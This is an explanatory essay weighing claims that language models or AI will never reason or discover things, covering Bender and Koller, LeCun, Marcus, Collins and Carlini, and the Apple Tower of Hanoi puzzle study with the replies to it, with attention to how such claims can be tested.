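Other researchers cited the argument, which covers any model that learns from text alone, as though it described a performance weakness that particular models happen to have. Bowman's examples include a 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues, who cited it for the claim that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in test data. In 2021 Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it as a reason for a new regularisation technique, which adjusts training so that a model fits its data less closely. A model trained with their technique still learns from text alone, so if the argument is right, the technique can't help.

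Bender and Koller also make a prediction about behaviour, which is that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Their octopus fails one. They also put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give usable advice. The prediction does not follow from the definition of meaning. It also depends on the empirical premise that text holds too little information about bears and sticks for a system to work out a good answer. A text-only model that gave good practical advice in unfamiliar situations would count against the prediction, although a defender could dismiss any test the model passes as not "sufficiently sensitive". No test score could count against the claim about meaning itself. An opponent would have to reject the definition or show that text does contain enough information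 to recover the missing half of each pair.

The paper also claims less than its reputation suggests, since Bender and Koller accept that large language models may become important components of a system that does understand language.

### LeCun and Marcus on language models

LeCun has long held that autoregressive language models, which write their answers one token at a time, will never reach general intelligence, according to Futurism. AI Scroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion*, a profile of LeCun and his company AMI Labs, lists three of his reasons: errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, predicting the next token can't produce planning or a grasp of causes, and text can't convey an understanding of the physical world. He has also said that language models fall short even of a cat, which intuitively understands how objects behave.

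These reasons apply to different sets of systems. The first concerns how a model generates its output and, as the previous section showed, holds only if errors are permanent. The second concerns the training objective, so anyone making it must account for models that developers have since trained by reinforcement learning to reach a goal. The third covers only models that learn from text alone. A single product can be autoregressive, trained partly by reinforcement learning and able to process video, and then only the first reason fully applies to it.

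In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that learn models of the world from sensory input, have consistent memory and plan their actions to reach a goal. So an autoregressive model that planned and acted well in unfamiliar physical surroundings, without a separately designed world model, would be strong evidence against his claim. Success at mathematics would be evidence against his second reason but would have little bearing on his third.

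The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, writes that he believes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and resourcefulness of human intelligence, is achievable, but he doesn't think large language models will get there on their own. Adapting a line from Dreyfus, he calls deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a better ladder that won't necessarily get you to the moon. He expects trustworthy general AI to need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

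In December 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still hallucinate, make foolish errors and reason unreliably. Three years later he found the same faults in every later GPT model and in the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek families, and concluded that these faults are inherent in the technology. Their persistence across so many models is better evidence than the failure of one model would be. But a model that invents one reference in three and a model that invents one in ten thousand both "still hallucinate", so that description can stay true even if the problem almost disappears.

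Marcus would need to give an error rate to make his claim testable. He says the field should aspire to the reliability of calculators. People aren't that reliable either, so a model could miss that standard and still match human intelligence. A fairer counterexample would be a language model that, without tools, made no more factual and reasoning errors than a careful expert.

### Collins on frontier science

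In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), the sociologist Harry Collins separates two kinds of scientific work. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people never could, in closed spaces, where scientists already agree on the data and the rules. He counts chess, mathematics and protein folding as closed spaces. At the frontier, scientists must decide what to look for and what counts as data or as a result, and he does not think AI can yet do this. The magazine's editors note that OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem in mathematics. By Collins's account, this would not count against his argument, because mathematics is a closed space.

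His reason is that human knowledge belongs to groups, and newcomers absorb it by living and talking with members. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. The short wire turned out to be essential, but for some time scientists could learn this only from a group with a working laser. A model trained on published papers would have learned the circuit but not how to mount the capacitor.

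Deciding what to ignore depends on the same kind of knowledge. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They declined to follow it up for reasons such as its style, its unfamiliar journal and the author's thin record, few of which appear in print as rules.

The editors' introduction to Collins's article says AI can "never" make a genuine discovery without involvement with practising scientists. Collins, asking whether a machine can mimic human intelligence, answers "Not yet", and he and Thorne write that unforeseeable developments could overturn their arguments. They can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from conversation, although they think it would first need something like a general training in physics. As they describe it, the limit comes from what models have access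 to, which a developer could change. Yet elsewhere in the same paper they state flatly that language model technology "is not going to exceed human understanding", a much broader claim than their evidence supports.

Collins and Thorne also argue that models appear to become cleverer because people write more about a problem and a settled answer enters the text that models learn from. Some improvement surely happens this way. The explanation predicts little progress on problems that nobody has discussed, so one could test it by holding the training text fixed, adding reinforcement learning, and setting newly invented problems. A large gain would count against it. The best evidence against the claim about frontier science would be a model that changed what specialists in a field like gravitational-wave physics accept as a signal, without a human expert making that judgement for it.

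*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a Google DeepMind position paper, goes further than Collins and calls language models "structurally incapable" of abduction, the creative step of inventing a cause for a surprising fact. It says that Einstein did this by imagining physical sensations, and that models cannot. That might explain how Einstein did it, but a claim of structural incapacity also needs a reason why abduction can't be done any other way.

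In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning steps produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an effect does not exist. The difference between model types suggests that the narrow range is a limit of particular models rather than of AI in general. The same may or may not be true of the missing null hypotheses, and the title rightly leaves this open by referring only to "contemporary" AI.

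### What "all future AI" refers to

These critics all specify the kind of system they mean, but many people make claims about AI as a whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces, as well as to language models. She regards grouping them as part of a marketing pitch, since it suggests that one flexible thing does all these jobs. She writes that discussing AI without a working definition risks incoherence.

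Bender describes the systems on her list as separate and purpose-built. That fits a protein-folding program better than it fits current general models, some of which translate, transcribe speech and describe photographs with the same weights. But her point about the word "AI" is even stronger for future systems, because they include designs that nobody has thought of yet.

"No future AI will make a scientific discovery" is a claim about every member of an undefined group, so a single exception would refute it. To support it, a critic would need a reason that applies to all possible designs, and none of the arguments above provides one. "Some future AI will make a scientific discovery" needs only one example, so it can turn out true even if "AI" covers unrelated kinds of machine. But it can never be proved false unless it includes a date. And a discovery by a protein-folding program would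 tell us little about what a chatbot can do.

### Carlini on why nobody can state an upper bound

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) responds to the comparison between language models and a tower or hot-air balloon that can't reach the moon. He argues that physical laws explain why a tower or balloon can't get there, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Instead, he says, critics name a limit they think models can't pass, and when a model passes it, they name another.

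He discusses several such claimed limits. One is that a model can't do better than its training data, but researchers trained language models on chess games between weak players, and the models played better than anyone in those games. Another is that a model can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead, which stopped being true once models wrote out their intermediate steps. The claim he finds hardest to dismiss is that models can't produce new knowledge. It is also hard to state precisely, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. He asks critics to say in advance what specific thing a model would have to do to change their minds. Until about 2021, he himself considered language models toys and thought that training on next-token prediction could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

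A true limit on one technology can be wrongly applied to a whole kind of system. In one of Carlini's examples, physics rules out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch. An engineer in the 1940s who concluded that computers could never fit a million switches into that space would have been wrong, because the limit applied only to vacuum tubes, which transistors later replaced.

Carlini's argument supports wide uncertainty rather than a forecast of continued progress, since a limit might be close even if nobody can say what it is. He writes that anyone who claims a machine will outperform people at everything also has to show that this is possible, and can't simply demand that critics prove otherwise. He suspects that some fundamental obstacle exists, but admits that he has no idea what it is. He compares AI to spaceflight. NASA was founded in 1958 and landed people on the moon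 in 1969. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted bases on other planets, but funding then fell. Writing in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini thought it possible that within three to five years models would surpass experts at most intellectual work, and also possible that they would only get somewhat better and cheaper.

### Alexander on new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that if human-level AI requires a new paradigm, it must be far off. A new paradigm here means a basic approach as different from today's as the transformer was from earlier designs. He observes that the critics of language models who say one is needed disagree about how much must change. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning without language models, while Marcus expects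 it to combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years can be expected to last about t more. His figures match a simple formula. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point between one breakthrough and the next, and the last one was t years ago, the probability that the next arrives within y years is

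y / (t + y).

Setting this to 25% gives y = t/3, 50% gives y = t, and 75% gives y = 3t.

| Size of the breakthrough needed | Years since the last one (in 2026) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Like modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column, in which even a major new paradigm could arrive by about 2030. By the same formula, the last column gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. His own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The calculation also assumes that one breakthrough of this size will be enough.

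He gives reasons to expect a shorter wait than the formula implies. The field has far more researchers than before, AI systems can increasingly help them, and companies already own the computing power to scale up a new idea quickly. He adds that companies have little reason to look for a replacement while larger language models keep improving, but would search hard if the improvement stopped. These reasons are reasonable, but he doesn't quantify them. He doesn't need numbers to argue that "language models will never do this" and "AI will not do this soon" are separate claims, and that evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

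### Is it still a language model?

The arguments of LeCun, Marcus, and Bender and Koller all depend on what counts as a language model, and developers have changed their systems since the critics first made these arguments. Besides adding reinforcement learning and tools, developers now train models on images and store notes from earlier conversations for the model to read later. Whether the resulting systems count as language models depends on which of three current definitions is used.

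| What "language model" means | Still one after reinforcement learning? | With tools? | After training on images? | With stored notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to predict text | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that writes its output one token at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model working without outside aids | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Bender and Koller use the first definition. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, relied on something like the second in early 2025, when critics were saying that reasoning models succeeded because they were more than language models. He replied that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has the same next-token design that those critics had called a dead end, and no symbolic reasoning component. A variant, R1 Zero, reached a similar level of reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples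 from people. Another team needed only about 1,000 examples to teach a model complex reasoning. Sanfilippo took this as a hint that pre-training on text had already supplied most of what the models needed.

Earlier in 2024, François Chollet described language models as working by memorisation and interpolation. Chollet had created ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to test how well a system adapts to new problems. In December, after seeing how OpenAI's newly announced reasoning model o3 did on these puzzles, he wrote that people would need to revise their intuitions about AI. He suggested, in what he called speculation, that o3 overcame the old weakness by searching through many possible chains of thought. In response, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he wasn't sure o3 still qualified as a language model, since it was doing much more than next-token prediction.

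Marcus uses the third definition. He sees a model that calls a calculator or runs a program as evidence that language models are only a partial solution, whereas a defender of language models sees the same product as a language model that has learned to use a calculator.

People can agree on every detail of how o3 works and still disagree about what kind of system it is, so studying it more closely won't settle the question. It is more useful to ask which property a critic's argument depends on and whether the new system still has it. Bender and Koller's Java example depends on the model never seeing what a program does. Developers now reward models for code that passes tests when it runs, which supplies some of the missing information, so the example no longer describes those models. Collins's argument depends on models lacking access to the unwritten knowledge of expert groups. Reinforcement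 learning on mathematics problems does not provide that access, so his argument applies to o3 as much as to GPT-4.

### How each side can protect its claim

After a system does something its kind was said to be incapable of, a critic can keep the claim true by narrowing it to exclude that system, but the claim then covers fewer of the systems people use. One reader commenting on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten agreed that language models are intrinsically limited and added that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". Both statements may be true under some definition of a language model. But someone who heard in 2022 that language models could never reason, and took this as a forecast about AI companies' products, would have been misled.

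Narrowing a claim is legitimate if the critic stated the limit beforehand. Marcus did so in December 2022, when he wrote about what GPT-4 could do "by itself" and without external aids. He is entitled to point to that qualification now, and the success of a model with tools does not refute his claim. But the claim also gives little guidance about what a model with tools will be able to do.

The other way to save a claim is to redefine the ability, and "discovery" is especially easy to redefine. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) takes as its standard the chemist August Kekulé's realisation, after a daydream, that benzene has a ring structure. By that demanding standard, a model that proves an open conjecture may not have made a discovery, because it introduced no new concept. Collins's distinction between closed and frontier science has a similar weakness, because a critic could reclassify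 any field as closed once AI succeeds in it. Collins has at least committed himself on some cases, treating molecular biology as closed and using gravitational-wave physics to illustrate judgements he says models can't make.

The meaning of "reasoning" often shifts from the results a system gets to the process it uses. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, asks whether a model reasons as people do or produces text that looks like reasoning. The difference matters in practice because a system that reaches right answers by an unfamiliar process may fail in unfamiliar ways. But a critic who means the process should say so from the start, because answers alone, right or wrong, can't settle a claim about process.

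Defenders of AI can also avoid refutation, most simply by promising that some future system will succeed without saying when. Collins and Thorne joke about "von Neumann's constant", by which a great breakthrough is always the same number of years away. Marvin Minsky's forecast from around 1970, which Carlini quotes, was easier to refute because it gave a timeframe. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and by the end of that decade it was clear that he had been wrong.

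A defender can also cite one unreleased model as proof of what "AI" can do. One such model is enough to refute "no AI system can do this", but it is a poor reply to a doctor or teacher who says that the available tools can't do it. When o3's results on Chollet's puzzles appeared in December 2024, only a small group could use the model. Running its cheaper configuration on 400 puzzles had cost $6,677, and Willison estimated that the more powerful one, which used about 172 times as much computing power, would have cost over $1.1 million. The results refuted the claim that no AI system could solve most of these puzzles, but the systems available to the public that month still failed at most of them.

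## Experiments that show a failure, and whether the model or the test failed

Critics of language models often cite experiments in which current models fail. But a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an answer too long to fit in its output or a problem with no solution. Apple researchers published an experiment in June 2025 that had both faults, and it also found a failure that remained after other researchers removed the faults.

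### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase one notch at a time while the rules stayed the same. They used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap the positions of red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
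- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

Before the largest disk in a Tower of Hanoi can move, all the smaller ones must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to sit on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

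Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The models had no tools and had to list every move in a single answer. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

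On the easiest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on the largest ones the accuracy of both types fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference in the two puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude was nearly perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

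Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they also called their puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, writing that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote", and that anyone who considers language models a direct route to AGI that could transform society for the good is kidding themselves. His claim is about language models in general, but the new evidence for it came from a handful of models in one configuration.

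### What a collapse looks like at a constant error rate

Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would drop steeply even if the model were equally reliable at every move. A steep drop by itself therefore doesn't show that something in the model gives way at a certain size, as the word "collapse" suggests. For an error rate of 1% per move, the formula (1 − e)ⁿ from LeCun's argument gives these figures.

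| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, so its reliability per move was not constant. Still, a steep drop in accuracy alone can't show that a model reasons differently above some threshold.

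Shojaee and colleagues tested whether slips came mainly from the randomness with which a model picks each token. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always picked the most probable token. It failed every eight-disk tower, whereas it had solved 18% of them with the usual randomness. Random choice was therefore not the main cause. The test still doesn't rule out a steady error rate, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

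### Output limits

The most widely shared reply to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was a joke. Alex Lawsen wrote most of it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in a thread on the social network Bluesky, quotes Lawsen later admitting that he intended it as "obvious satire". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen described it as full of errors. But some of its points are sound, and Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made several of them in earnest, so each point has to be checked separately.

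Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With 64,000 tokens it can list about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Shojaee and colleagues at Apple originally tested larger towers too, but according to Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, none of the models had room for the correct answer with 15 or 20 disks. Those failures are not evidence about the models' ability to reason, and the researchers have since removed every tower above 12 disks.

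The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a complete answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus makes this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, though he agrees that the Apple researchers should have dealt with the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that, with eight disks, the models typically make their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255.

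An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. That figure assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which the models did not do. The corrected version concedes that the collapse comes well before the real limit, but still concludes that the failures reflect constraints on length, because models may stop early even when they have room to continue.

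There is some evidence that models stop early. When Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model wrote that puzzles with nine or more disks needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working through them. Chan regards the drop in reasoning effort as a sign of good judgement. Stopping early plausibly explains the failures on the largest towers, but he reports it only from nine disks up, and accuracy had already fallen at seven and eight.

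A fairer test is to ask for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer is long. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, making ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Each request asked for the same small number of moves, starting from the position the model had reached in the previous one. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and it wrote less per request once the puzzle was too hard for it. Ten attempts per size is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that output length was the main problem.

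### River crossings with no solution

The River Crossing objection is correct. For six or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a boat that holds three people, and mathematicians have proved that the puzzle then has no solution. A model that recognised this would have scored zero. Lawsen and Chan both pointed out the error, and the Apple researchers now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their finding still holds because most models already fail at three pairs.

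Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the size at which most of Apple's models failed. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

With a boat that holds four, the large puzzles can be solved by repeating one simple step. Two actors cross with their agents, and one of these pairs brings the boat back. This takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. With a boat for three, two pairs can't travel together, so a solver has to split pairs up and plan who waits where. A puzzle with a long solution may therefore need less searching than one with a short solution, which makes it risky to predict how a model will do at one size from its failure at another.

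Success on small puzzles is just as poor a guide. Marcus warns that when a model solves the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, people may wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. He accepts that bigger models might do better, but says nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for a given problem.

### Answers given as code

A model that can't list the 32,767 moves needed to solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi can still write a short program that prints them. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write one. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

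Critics and defenders disagree about what this shows. Marcus counts it as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as code. He and the Apple researchers compare the puzzles to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what they understand. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the more telling result was that models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT already let it run code. He also doubts he could write out 1,023 moves himself without a mistake, and says he would write a script.

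Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that a model can work out new puzzles, because textbooks and websites are full of such programs. It does show that the models knew the method, even though they couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. Whether the program counts as a success depends on the claim. Someone forecasting what AI products will do should include the tools that come with them, while someone studying what a model can do unaided should leave them out and say so.

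Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't perform sequential steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. But writing a program is a different skill from carrying out its steps. It requires stating a rule once, which the computer then applies reliably thousands of times.

### A million moves without an error

In late 2025 a system built on a small, non-reasoning model solved a 20-disk tower, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and gave each call to the model a single move to make. The procedure for each move was as follows:

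1. The software gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software throws away any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

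Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The correct answer then wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model made a mistake in roughly one step in a thousand when its answers were short. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of completing the whole puzzle.

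| Lead required | Chance that every move is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues compared two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that went wrong in both. In the full run, however, the model got some steps wrong repeatedly, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, with the error rate rising to around 10% in answers of more than about 700 tokens. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

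Both the model and the scaffold contributed to this result. The model only had to read a position, apply a rule and write down the new position, which it did correctly about 999 times in 1,000. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, while the software kept the record and corrected mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues did not test whether the model could find a strategy, because they wanted to test execution alone.

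So the result refutes the claim that no system built from language models can carry out a very long procedure without error, but it doesn't contradict Apple's finding that models fail when they must produce the whole solution in one answer. The models Apple tested were also given the algorithm, and it didn't help, but gpt-4.1-mini could follow a strategy well when it saw only one position at a time. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests of individual moves, the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. These results suggest that models have more trouble keeping track over a long answer than applying the rule.

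Adding software does not always help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns solving the Tower of Hanoi. The pair did worse than one copy alone. It struggled with four or more disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without finishing the puzzle.

| Experiment | Model | What it had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, o3-mini | All the moves in one answer | Collapse at about 8 disks |
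| Lawsen | Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A program that prints the moves | Mostly correct at 15 disks, few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few moves at a time | Failure from about 8 disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few moves each in turn | Trouble from 4 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | gpt-4.1-mini | One move per call, with the strategy supplied and voting | No errors at 20 disks |

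The claim that language models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi fits some rows of this table and contradicts others. The voting method works only if someone defines the steps beforehand and the right answer at each step is more likely than any single wrong one. A puzzle with fixed rules easily meets these conditions, but writing a legal brief may not.

None of these experiments tested whether the failure would last. Chan argues that a case for a fundamental limit needs either a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and also a reason why the limit will survive researchers' efforts to remove it. The Apple paper carefully measures several models from 2025, but it doesn't provide a proof, a trend, or a reason to expect the limit to survive.

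### Test sets built from a model's failures

In a short post, Willison (2025) compared the Apple paper to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. Such questions are useful for finding faults, but a set of questions chosen because a model gets them wrong, called an adversarial test set, doesn't measure how often the model is wrong in general.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions, a model answers 900 correctly, and they keep only the 100 it missed. The model scores zero on the finished test. A model that answered 99.9% of questions correctly would also score zero if the researchers wrote 100,000 questions and kept only the 100 it missed. Both scores are zero because of how the questions were selected, so a reader who sees only the final test can't tell a fairly good model from an excellent one.

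Comparisons between models become unreliable too. A model weaker than the first might get 80% of the original questions right, with mistakes unrelated to the first model's. It would then score about 80% on the finished test and appear far better than the first model. If it instead made the same mistakes as the first model, it would score about zero, as the first model does.

When a test keeps only the questions a model got wrong, some of those failures may be due to chance. If the model had a 10% chance of getting any question wrong, with no question harder than another, it would score about 90% on this "hard" test when run again. A newer model could score the same without being any better. To avoid mistaking that score for improvement, researchers can retest the original model too and report how many questions they discarded.

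The Apple puzzles have a milder version of this problem, because the researchers reported the sizes that models solved as well as those they failed. Any system that sometimes makes an uncorrected error will fail a Tower of Hanoi if the tower is tall enough, so a collapse is informative only because of the size at which it happens, which can differ between models and configurations.

### How much the configuration changes a score

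Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do, can change a result as much as replacing the model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's work on agentic tasks, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. They also cite a study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues, in which the ranking of the leading models changed with the prompt format, the random seed and even the hardware.

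As part of a larger audit of published studies, Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such differences might add up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model must fix. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% at its highest reasoning setting and apply nine downgrades, which reduce it to 9.9%. Three of the downgrades rest on measured scores, and the other six are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons. Four of the nine also replace the model.

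| Downgrade | Share of the score kept | Score left | Basis | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | 73% | Measured | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 88% | 64% | Measured | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 53% | 34% | Measured | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 69% | 23% | Estimated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |
| Five others together | 42% | 9.9% | Estimated | None stated |

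All three measured steps involve a change of model, so none isolates the effect of a setting. The largest loss, labelled "scaffold", also includes the effect of any other differences between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor. Multiplying the shares assumes that the downgrades act independently, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that in practice they interact and can compensate for one another. They present the figures as an illustration, so the fall from 80.8% to 9.9% is not a measured effect of poor elicitation. The arithmetic does show how small losses can accumulate, since nine downgrades that each cut the score by a tenth would leave 39% of it.

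A clean measurement keeps the model fixed and changes one setting. Apple's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off comes close to this, and the effect depended on the size of the puzzle. A researcher who had tested only the largest puzzles, where the model failed either way, would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

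## The same tests repeated on later models

In a retest, researchers give a later model the same test as an earlier one, or a close equivalent. This provides direct evidence of whether a failure carries over to the next generation, which a single experiment such as Apple's puzzle study does not. Retests are most useful when researchers record the model, date and score each time, because a failure can shrink a lot without disappearing.

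### Misleading sentences and ambiguous pronouns

SQuAD is a reading test in which a model answers questions about a paragraph. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang, computer scientists at Stanford, added a misleading sentence to each paragraph. If the question was about a quarterback in a particular Super Bowl, for example, the extra sentence might name a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". These sentences fooled models far more often than they fooled people.

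Jia and Liang made two versions of the test. For the harder one, they tried several misleading sentences on the model and kept the one that lowered its score most, while for the easier one they chose a sentence at random. Bowman collected the F1 scores below, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Version of the test | ReasoNet, the best system Jia and Liang tested (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
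|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Easier misleading sentences | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Harder misleading sentences | 39 | 64 | 69 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half, from 61 points to 31 on the harder version and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. But in 2019 the misleading sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points on the harder version, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. Bowman knew of no results from later models on these questions.

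Winograd schemas test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. According to Bowman, BERT scored slightly below chance on a version of this test with few training examples. Its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models have nearly identical architectures, so BERT's failure was not inherent to that kind of architecture. DeBERTa was trained differently, and its largest version had about four times as many weights as BERT's, but the two scores don't show which change mattered more.

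### Questions that GPT-2 got wrong

Critics have also published single questions as evidence of what language models lack. In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences that called for common sense. One described stacking kindling and logs in a fireplace and dropping in some matches, and GPT-2 failed to say that this starts a fire. GPT-3 came out later that year and completed most of the sentences correctly. Marcus and Ernest Davis then published new failures. In one, a person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having them drink it and die. When Scott Alexander retried these examples in 2022, a newer version of GPT-3 got most of them right.

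Each round refuted the claim that language models would keep failing those particular questions, but not Marcus's broader claim that new failures of common sense would keep turning up, as they did in 2020. Testing the broader claim would require counting how many new questions a critic must try before finding a failure, which nobody in these exchanges did.

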